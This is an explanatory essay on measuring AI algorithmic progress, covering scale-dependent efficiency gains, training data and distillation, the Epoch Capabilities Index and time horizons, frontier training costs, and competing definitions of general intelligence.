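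The small gain at modest scale may also explain why nobody made the correction before 2022. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

### Adding up the sources

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. For the switch from LSTMs, the calculation starts at 10¹⁵ FLOP, where the retro Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9 divided by 1.33, or about 6. With an exponent of 0.089, this gain grows in proportion to C^0.33. The 2023 budget is 13 million times larger, so the gain grows about 217-fold, to roughly 1,300. The researchers' more exact figure is 1,309, which they split between the new design and the corrected proportions.

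| Source of the gain | Factor at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, in Kaplan's proportions | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Innovations with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply, so a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a 10-fold one. Two innovations, both scale-dependent, account for 88% of the total. The total gain is equivalent to 2.1 times a year, and is smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

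If this account is right, large developers benefited far more than small ones. The same calculation gives only about a 20-fold gain for a developer training with 10¹⁶ FLOP. The large developer's effective compute grows by a factor 168 times larger, even if neither spends more. In the earlier example of three developers, everyone became more efficient by the same factor, so the ratios between their effective compute stayed the same.

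The choice of reference method also matters much more when gains depend on scale. Suppose developers train ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without inventing anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, while the same models' advantage over ordinary Transformers would stay at a factor of 2, with no yearly improvement.

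### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The obvious weakness is that the experiments were small. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors that were already several generations old, and the largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The total for 2023 therefore relies on extending a fitted curve by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI objects that the scale-dependence may change with scale, and would like someone to repeat the experiment with more compute.

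Small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimated gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The range includes Ho and colleagues' estimate, but its low end is 45 times smaller. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the gain across the whole range.

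The LSTM exponent is the more doubtful of the two. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and nobody has put similar work into LSTMs since they went out of fashion. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning might produce an LSTM that scales better, which would shrink the gain. The statistical interval around their exponent, plus or minus 0.001, doesn't account for that possibility.

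A commenter on Byrnes's post also objected that Ho and colleagues had data on models from different years trained with similar amounts of compute, so their statistical fit should be able to separate new methods from larger budgets. If the later models were no better than earlier ones trained with similar compute, the fit would show no progress. But the commenter conceded that date and compute rise together so closely in the data that the separation is unreliable in practice. Later work by Ho, Denain and colleagues has the same gap. They assumed in their main estimate that better methods raise capability equally at every budget, and left the alternative for future research.

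Another reader listed more than a dozen techniques that the ablations didn't cover, from recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that the paper stops in 2023 and most of these techniques came later. The accounting therefore explains the older trend much better than it explains current progress.

Some evidence also suggests that the paper understates scale-dependence. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but both studies find that the gain grows with compute.

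### Progress with compute held constant

Forethought, a research organisation, used the paper's original 2025 version to compare the recorded efficiency gain with what it would have been if compute budgets had not grown. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Without that growth, the compute needed would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7 or so, and the yearly efficiency gain would have been 1.9-fold instead of 3.5-fold.

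Forethought points out that even the slower rate comes mostly from the switch to Transformers, without which progress at constant compute would be much slower still. The 13-month figure is also specific to a compute budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP and would differ at other budgets.

These numbers need care because the revision changed the accounting. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises the 2025 version, in which the two scale-dependent innovations accounted for 91% of the gain at a budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The revised total is smaller and refers to a smaller budget, but the conclusion still holds. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP with the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years, so methods may have improved more slowly than hardware at that scale.

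A halt in the growth of compute could also make new methods harder to find. A method with a modest advantage in a small test may have a large one at full scale, and a developer who can't run the larger test may discard it. Forethought argues that better methods become easier to find when compute keeps growing. By now, it reasons, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so somebody would have noticed the Transformer's advantage.

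None of this has a clear counterpart in post-training. Forethought expects reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers to depend on scale, since a model must already succeed sometimes before a program can reward it. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

### The case for better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge says he thinks most of the gains credited to better algorithms came from changes in training data. He compares Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, with Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023. He considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's training data was larger and included vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which closely resemble the tasks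 in popular benchmarks.

Millidge makes exceptions for some methods, especially reinforcement learning with checkable answers, though he notes that it also depends on good data. He also points to spending on training data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI laboratories. He says he has no detailed evidence and is relying on his experience in the field. He proposes training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

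Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

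Multiplying the two gains gives a 44-fold improvement, but the measured improvement from changing both was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the ablations, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain. Patel and Han say that data and recipes contribute almost independently, by which they mean that the two effects roughly add up in the benchmark score. This doesn't require the savings in compute to multiply.

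The choice of test affects the result too. The Pile, a dataset that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect this is because their benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they expect different data to do better on tests of coding or problem-solving.

It is also unclear whether data gains of this size extend to the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. Better recipes may become more valuable as compute grows, because many of them are meant to keep very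 large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a 10¹⁹ FLOP experiment hardly tests.

The data explanation and the scale explanation conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different measurements. Better training data helps only slightly with text prediction, as Byrnes notes, so scale-dependent methods are the more likely cause of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain. But well-targeted data can help a lot with the benchmarks used in recent estimates of faster progress. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year before its post without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

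Gains from data are also limited. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same collection of web pages, and filtering that collection can only improve the data so much. To get new material, developers can pay experts, which a small laboratory can't easily afford, or generate it with another model.

### Distillation and the missing teacher

Generating training data with a larger model is close to distillation, and researchers usually don't count the larger model's compute in either case, as Epoch AI notes.

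How far this inflates the gain depends on how many students share a teacher. Suppose the teacher took 100 units of compute and each student takes 3, as with DistilBERT, not counting the compute the teacher uses to produce its outputs. Counting the student alone gives a 33-fold gain. If the teacher has only one student, the total is 103 units and there is no gain. With ten students, each one's share of the total is 13 units and the gain is 7.7-fold. With a hundred students, the gain is 25-fold. If a teacher is widely used, the 33-fold figure is reasonable for the industry as a whole, but a forecaster still can't use it to predict when someone could build the same capability without a teacher.

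Byrnes and a commenter on his post disagreed about whether distillation can sustain a trend. The commenter argued that it gives a single jump when developers first adopt it, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough to sustain the trend. If the teacher models keep improving, a 40-billion-parameter student of a new teacher may match a 100-billion-parameter student of an old one, so the size needed for a given score keeps falling. On this view, the trend lasts only as long as the largest models keep improving.

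Distillation can't fully explain fast measured progress. Epoch AI points out that some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very rapid gains. But those exclusions rely on what developers disclose, and a developer may not say that a larger model wrote some of the training data.

### The nanochat comparison

Byrnes also checked his account against a case with known costs. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. In early 2026, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source project, nanochat, trained a model for $73 that matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, which looks like strong support for the usual 8-month estimate.

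But the $73 is a cost in dollars, and much of the fall had nothing to do with training compute. Byrnes offers this as a plausible breakdown:

| Source | Factor | Reduces the FLOP needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | No |
| Fuller use of the hardware | 2.5 | No |
| Better learning methods | 5 | Yes |
| Better data | 8 | Yes |
| All together | 600 | |

Only the last two sources count as gains in training compute efficiency. Together they account for a 40-fold gain, or 1.7 times a year, which halves the compute needed about every 16 months. By Byrnes's own figures, then, the agreement with the 8-month estimate is a coincidence.

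Those figures are guesses he chose to fit the total, and he says he has no experience training language models. The comparison shows that his account is possible but doesn't confirm the split. It also covers a model that was already small by the standards of 2020, so it can't reveal gains that appear only at large scale.

### Checking a claimed gain

Suppose a company announces that its new model matches last year's best with 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁴. A reader can test this claim of a tenfold gain with a few questions. The answers below are invented to show how much the figure can change.

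*At what scale?* You need a second measurement, at a different compute budget, to tell whether a gain depends on compute. If the gain was only fourfold at 10²¹ FLOP, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. On that trend, a university group with 10¹⁹ FLOP would save less than 40% of its compute.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline, and last year's model may have been inefficient even for its time. If a published recipe already reaches the same score with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the new method improves on what rivals can use today by a factor of 2.

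When a new method also uses new data, part of the gain may come from the data. Ideally, somebody separates the two by training the old design on the new data. If switching both cut training from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, and the old design needs 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP on the new data, then the data accounts for a fourfold gain and the new method for the remaining factor of 2.5. A rival that can copy the method but can't get the data will miss the larger part. Testing the model on tasks unlike those the data targeted would also show whether the saving extends to them.

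The total should include the compute used for post-training and by any larger model that supplied answers or training text. If the larger model used 3 × 10²³ FLOP to write the text, the real requirement was 4 × 10²³ FLOP and the gain was a factor of 2.5, before counting the larger model's own training.

Forecasters can also count the same compute twice. In Byrnes's example, a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity doing useful work drops from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but a forecaster who had already assumed 60% use of the new chips would double-count the improvement by adding that gain.

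## Turning an efficiency gain into a forecast of frontier capability

A forecaster first multiplies the efficiency gain by the growth in training compute to get the growth in effective compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If training also becomes 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, or about 50-fold if training becomes 10 times as efficient.

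Over three years, that is the difference between 3,375-fold and 125,000-fold growth. Forecasting capability also requires converting effective compute into a score. Because scores rise with the logarithm of compute, the 37-fold gap in compute becomes a much smaller gap in scores.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The usual scale for this step is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from the statistical model that Ho, Denain and colleagues built to compare models that took different tests. The model predicts the score of an AI system on a benchmark:

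score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has an α of 3, the best system scores 50% on it, and capability then rises by 0.55 units a year. The best score rises to 84% after one year, 96% after two and 99% after three. The yearly gains shrink from 34 points to 12 and then 3, even though capability rises at a constant rate, so anyone who looked only at this benchmark would think progress had nearly stopped.

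The researchers had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible pairings of their 179 models and 38 benchmarks. This is enough because the benchmarks overlap. If two models were tested on the same mid-level benchmark, their scores on it connect an easy benchmark that only one of them was tested on to a hard benchmark that only the other was tested on. A program adjusts every C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

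Only differences on the scale are meaningful, because adding 1 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. The researchers set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so it does not assume that capability rises steadily. The best capability still rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

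The published index stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is about 24 index points and the trend is about 13 points a year.

The index's benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and leave out much economically useful work. Their weighting is also partly arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

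### From effective compute to a score

In the earlier formula, capability = k × ln(compute) + b, the average k was 0.168. Each tenfold rise in effective compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, to capability. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, capability rises by 0.45 units a year; if it grows 50-fold, capability rises by 0.66. Over three years the two forecasts differ by 0.6 units, slightly more than the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

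The observed trend of 0.55 lies between these forecasts, but this agreement isn't an independent test because the k of 0.168 comes from the same set of scores as the trend.

A forecaster can also go wrong by taking k from one source and the efficiency gain from another. The table pairs each Llama family's k with the efficiency gain calculated from it, and shows the predicted yearly rise in capability for each pair if compute grows 5-fold a year, grows 2-fold a year, or stops growing.

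| Source of k | k | Efficiency gain per year | Compute grows 5-fold | Compute grows 2-fold | Compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

As long as compute keeps growing 5-fold, the forecasts are almost identical. A small k makes the efficiency gain look large, but it also means that each multiple of effective compute adds less to the forecast, so the two errors cancel. If the forecaster instead combines the 20-fold gain from Llama 3.1 with the k from Llama 2, the forecast rises to 0.92.

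Forecasters who expect past trends in both compute and efficiency to continue can extrapolate them, so the disputed efficiency factor matters little to them. It matters a lot to those who expect compute growth to slow, because the forecasts in the last column differ by half. Even those forecasts may be too high, since efficiency gains that depend on scale would also shrink.

### From a score to a time horizon

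An index score doesn't tell most people what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore related their scores to time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. The researchers fitted the relation on about 60% of METR's models and used the rest to check it:

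time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The R² was 0.85, so the score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with data from only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get by chance with so few.

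By this formula, effective compute growth of 15-fold a year doubles the time horizon every 5 months, and growth of 50-fold doubles it every 3.4 months. The observed 0.55 units a year gives a doubling time of about 4 months. The paper's main text gives 5 months, but the calculation in its footnote gives 4.

Converting scores back to time horizons magnifies small errors. Adding 0.2 units to the score doubles the time horizon, and the ten best models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of each other. Extending the trend to October 2028 gives a score of about 4.4 and a reported time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, because a score of 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours. At 40 hours a week, 1,900 hours is most of a year's work.

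### The index up to September 2026

Epoch AI refitted the trend with data from 1 September 2026. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The line is based on record-setting models up to June 2026, so later models offer a small test of it. It predicted a score of 165 to 166 for September. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the leader that month, at 166. The line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

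The order of the leading models is less certain than the trend. Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, scored 162.5, but its 90% interval runs from 159 to 166. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together. A difference between scores from two editions may therefore come from this recalculation rather than from progress in capability.

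Choosing how far back to start the trend line is harder. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% that October. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a similar change in their own data, where the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Using the later slope instead of the 0.55 average raises a forecast by 0.14 units a year, the same effect as multiplying the efficiency gain by 2.3.

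There are two reasons to be cautious about the speed-up. When Ho, Denain and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time. The break they found also came several months before the first reasoning models, which are the most obvious cause. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of capability and found a break around the arrival of reasoning models in the index and at least one other measure. The pace of 14 points a year has now lasted about two years, so a forecaster would need a specific reason to use the older, slower trend instead.

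### Why catch-up progress overstates frontier progress

Many of the fastest efficiency estimates measure catch-up progress, or how much cheaper it becomes to match an older model, while a frontier forecast depends on how far better methods push the frontier. Researchers can observe catch-up directly because someone has trained both the older model and the cheaper one. As Aaron Scher of MIRI notes, measuring the effect on the frontier requires knowing how the old methods would have performed if scaled up, and usually nobody has scaled them up.

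Distillation shows why the two rates can differ. Suppose the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a student trained on its outputs matches it with 10²⁴. A forecaster who counts this as a tenfold efficiency gain will predict that 10²⁵ FLOP can now achieve what would otherwise take 10²⁶. But the student did well because it learned from the larger model's outputs, and no 10²⁶ FLOP model exists to train a 10²⁵ FLOP student in the same way. Epoch AI notes that the definition of effective compute does not work in this case.

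Followers also have the advantage of knowing that the capability is possible and, often, roughly how the leader achieved it. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. This would make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. However, Scher points out that better methods could matter especially at the frontier if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns there. He doesn't know how sharply returns diminish on practical tasks.

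The index contains an example of both kinds of progress. In August 2025, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b scored 136.8, matching the record o1-mini had set eleven months earlier. The record had since risen 13 points to 150. The small model's score shows how cheaply OpenAI could reproduce that earlier record, but it doesn't indicate how far the frontier had advanced.

To see what catch-up does to costs, suppose a model's final training run cost $100 million and the price of a FLOP stays constant.

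| Years later | Cost if efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Cost if it improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $100,000 |

At the slower rate, a well-funded start-up can reproduce the model after three years, while at the faster rate a university group can. The full cost would be higher, because neither figure includes staff, data, failed experiments or a teacher model.

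If a developer keeps spending $100 million, three years of the same 3-fold annual efficiency gains multiply its effective compute by 27, which adds only 0.55 units of capability. The frontier has been moving that far every year. Reproducing a given capability can therefore become 27 times cheaper while a developer with a constant budget falls two years behind the frontier.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

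The procedure errs in opposite directions on OpenAI's recent models, and for GPT-4.5 its forecast is too high. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at 10 times GPT-4's. The two models came out two years apart, so an efficiency gain of 3 times a year implies a 90-fold rise in effective compute and an extra 0.76 units of capability. An efficiency gain of 10 times a year implies an extra 1.16 units. Capability actually rose by 0.49 units, and the extra compute alone should account for 0.39 of that.

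Greater scale had worked about as well as expected. The same article compares GPT-4.5 with a trend line through eight Llama 3 models and finds it on or above that line. But GPT-4.5 lacked most of two years' worth of efficiency gains, which were showing up in reasoning models instead. The reasoning model o1, released ten weeks earlier, scored 5 points higher on the index.

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern.

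Epoch AI attributes the reversal to changes in post-training. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning methods then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut its pre-training cost from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, data and time, and it was under pressure from competitors.

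This source of improvement does not stay cheap for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it reaches 10% after four months and equals pre-training after eight. From then on, the total cost rises almost in proportion to post-training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

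These cases also show that the 5-fold growth rate, which describes the runs that use the most compute, doesn't always describe the best models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. One of them, o3, came out about two years after GPT-4 and had 0.91 more units of capability. With a k of 0.168, that gain requires a 225-fold rise in effective compute. Training compute rose at most 3-fold, so everything else contributed at least a factor of 75, or about 8 a year.

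A forecaster who assumed 5-fold growth in compute and a 3-fold efficiency gain would have predicted a 290-fold rise over the same period. That total is nearly right, but it overestimates compute growth and underestimates the efficiency gain, so the forecaster would badly misjudge the effect of a halt in compute growth.

### How much reasoning models added

Part of that factor of 8 a year comes from the change to reasoning models, and part of it isn't a saving in training. Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to measure the improvement from reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute it would take to match o1's score, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably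 built on.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the compute-equivalent gain was about 9. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

Ho and Berg used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, because users can switch the model's extended thinking on or off. Training and extended thinking each contributed about half the gain on a logarithmic scale, so if the total gain is a factor of 10, each accounts for a factor of about 3. Extended thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer, so users pay for that half of the gain every time they run the model.

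The estimate depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model came from. The fitted curve also leaves out other improvements within the GPT series, so it probably understates the gain. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement, while the gains were largest in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

A forecast depends on whether reasoning gave a single jump or a lasting increase in speed. A single tenfold gain is worth about 9 index points, or eight months of progress at the current rate. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models started about 5 points above the line for other models in September 2024 and was 8 points above it by the following February. The frontier has kept its faster pace since, whereas after a single jump it would have gone back to rising by 6 points a year. This suggests that developers went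 on finding improvements after the initial jump, though the trend alone doesn't show how much of the later rise came from longer and more expensive answers.

### The rising cost of the frontier

The largest training runs are getting more expensive, even as known capabilities get cheaper to reproduce. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost around $500 million. That is an increase of about 2.5-fold a year. The trend is rough because it rests on two figures from different sources, but if it continued, the largest run in mid-2028 would cost about $8 billion.

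The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, based on projections reported by the news outlet The Information. It thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4 to train, which would be under a tenth of the 2024 total. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments and other models. So GPT-5 could use less compute in its final run and still, in Epoch AI's view, cost more to develop.

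If developers can no longer afford to increase compute 5-fold a year and increase it only 2-fold, frontier capability would rise by 0.40 to 0.48 units a year instead of 0.59, based on the earlier table. Progress would therefore slow by a fifth to a third.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Efficiency gains might instead speed up if AI systems take over AI research, since better systems would then make further improvements. Models of this usually use a returns parameter, r, which Epoch AI defines so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Suppose the research workforce consists of AI systems and its output grows in proportion to efficiency. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much new research as the one before, from a workforce only twice as productive, so it takes twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 30% less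 time than the last. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Many of them assume that efficiency improves 3-fold a year, so a rate nearer 10-fold would raise them.

Compute may hold this process back. If much of the past gain came from larger training runs, the estimates of r wrongly attribute that progress to researchers. Some methods also work in small tests but fail in large ones, so even a vast automated workforce would need compute to test its ideas. Gains from better data may depend less on scale, which would weaken the compute limit. Phil Trammell's July 2026 report, which Epoch AI summarises, adds that parallel work has limits, because millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide a problem, coordinate and recombine their results. Epoch AI's post on efficiency leans against a runaway acceleration but gives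 about a 15% chance to efficiency improving 100,000-fold in a single year. There are early signs that AI is helping with the work itself. Contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged code that represented very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But that measures programmers' output, and r depends on how much efficiency their output adds.

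## Testing whether a better model is a more general one

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. Whether a higher-scoring model is also more general depends on the definition of "general", and researchers use two. Some mean breadth, the range of tasks a model already does well, while others mean efficiency at learning, or how little practice a model needs to do well at a new task.

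### Breadth and learning

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to sort the best-known definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most of them are about breadth. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an AGI should match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A model could meet either definition even if its developer had to train it on every task separately.

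François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests described below, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks. His definition adjusts for what the system knew beforehand, how much it practised, and how far the new situations differ from the ones it practised on. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a game, the one that needed ten rounds is more intelligent than the one that needed ten million.

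A model can become able to do more tasks without getting better at learning new ones, or the reverse. Suppose a model does 60 out of 100 office tasks well and needs 1,000 worked examples to learn each of the rest. Its developer collects examples for 20 more tasks, and the next version does 80. This version is broader but would still need 1,000 examples to learn the next task. A rival developer improves the learning method instead, so its model still does only 60 tasks but can learn a new one from 10 examples. The first developer's model would score much higher on a benchmark of the 100 tasks, even though the rival's could learn all 40 of its missing tasks from 400 examples.

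Some of the efficiency gains described earlier, such as those from training data that resembles a benchmark, probably work like the first developer's improvement. They don't necessarily make the model learn faster, which matters to a firm whose work is unlike anything in the training data.

### The objection that nothing is general

Goldfeder and his colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, think generality is the wrong target. They argue mainly that people aren't general either. Natural selection made humans good at what they needed to do to survive, and people don't notice the many tasks they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than him. People consider him good at chess because they compare him with other people.

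Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the human brain is general in another sense, because it could learn anything a computer can compute if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem. They add that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less to use on each task as the number of tasks grows. They would prefer developers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They reject Hendrycks's definition as needlessly narrow, and as inconsistent because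 it calls human abilities general. They reject Chollet's on similar grounds, since he concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

Much of this is an objection to the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the wording of a field's goal matters, because researchers who aim to imitate people will overlook useful things people can't do. But a forecaster can count the tasks a model does well, or time how fast it learns, without deciding whether humans are general. Goldfeder and colleagues favour measuring how fast a model adapts to new tasks, which they consider clearer than testing everything it can do. This measure is close to Chollet's, and someone must still choose the new tasks.

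The theorem is weaker support for specialisation than it seems. It covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks people care about have a lot in common. Benchmark scores also mostly show that models that improve in one subject improve in others, whereas they would tend to fall behind in others if specialisation always won.

### How far one number predicts the rest

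Epoch AI's index reduces each model to a single number, which makes sense only if scores on different benchmarks rise together. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked this by predicting each model's benchmark scores from its number and comparing the predictions with the real results. On average, the number accounted for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* compares the index to an IQ test, which is also meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks.

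This is good evidence that models have become broader, but it has two limits. The predictions were compared with the same scores used to fit the index, so predictions for a new benchmark would probably be worse. The data also cover models of very different ages and sizes. Across a primary school, taller children generally read better because they are older, but height is little help in guessing who reads best within one class. Similarly, an index that easily separates GPT-4 from GPT-5 may not show which of two leading models is better at a particular subject.

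The correlations also don't show why scores rise together. Models may have a common underlying ability, or developers may work on every popular subject at once. Either would produce a similar pattern, and neither would show how quickly a model learns something new.

### Where models depart from the common trend

The prediction errors show where laboratories' models differ. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its overall number and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into code and Google into images.

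Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. They use the same scale as the general index, so a model with a mathematics score of 170 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general score of 170.

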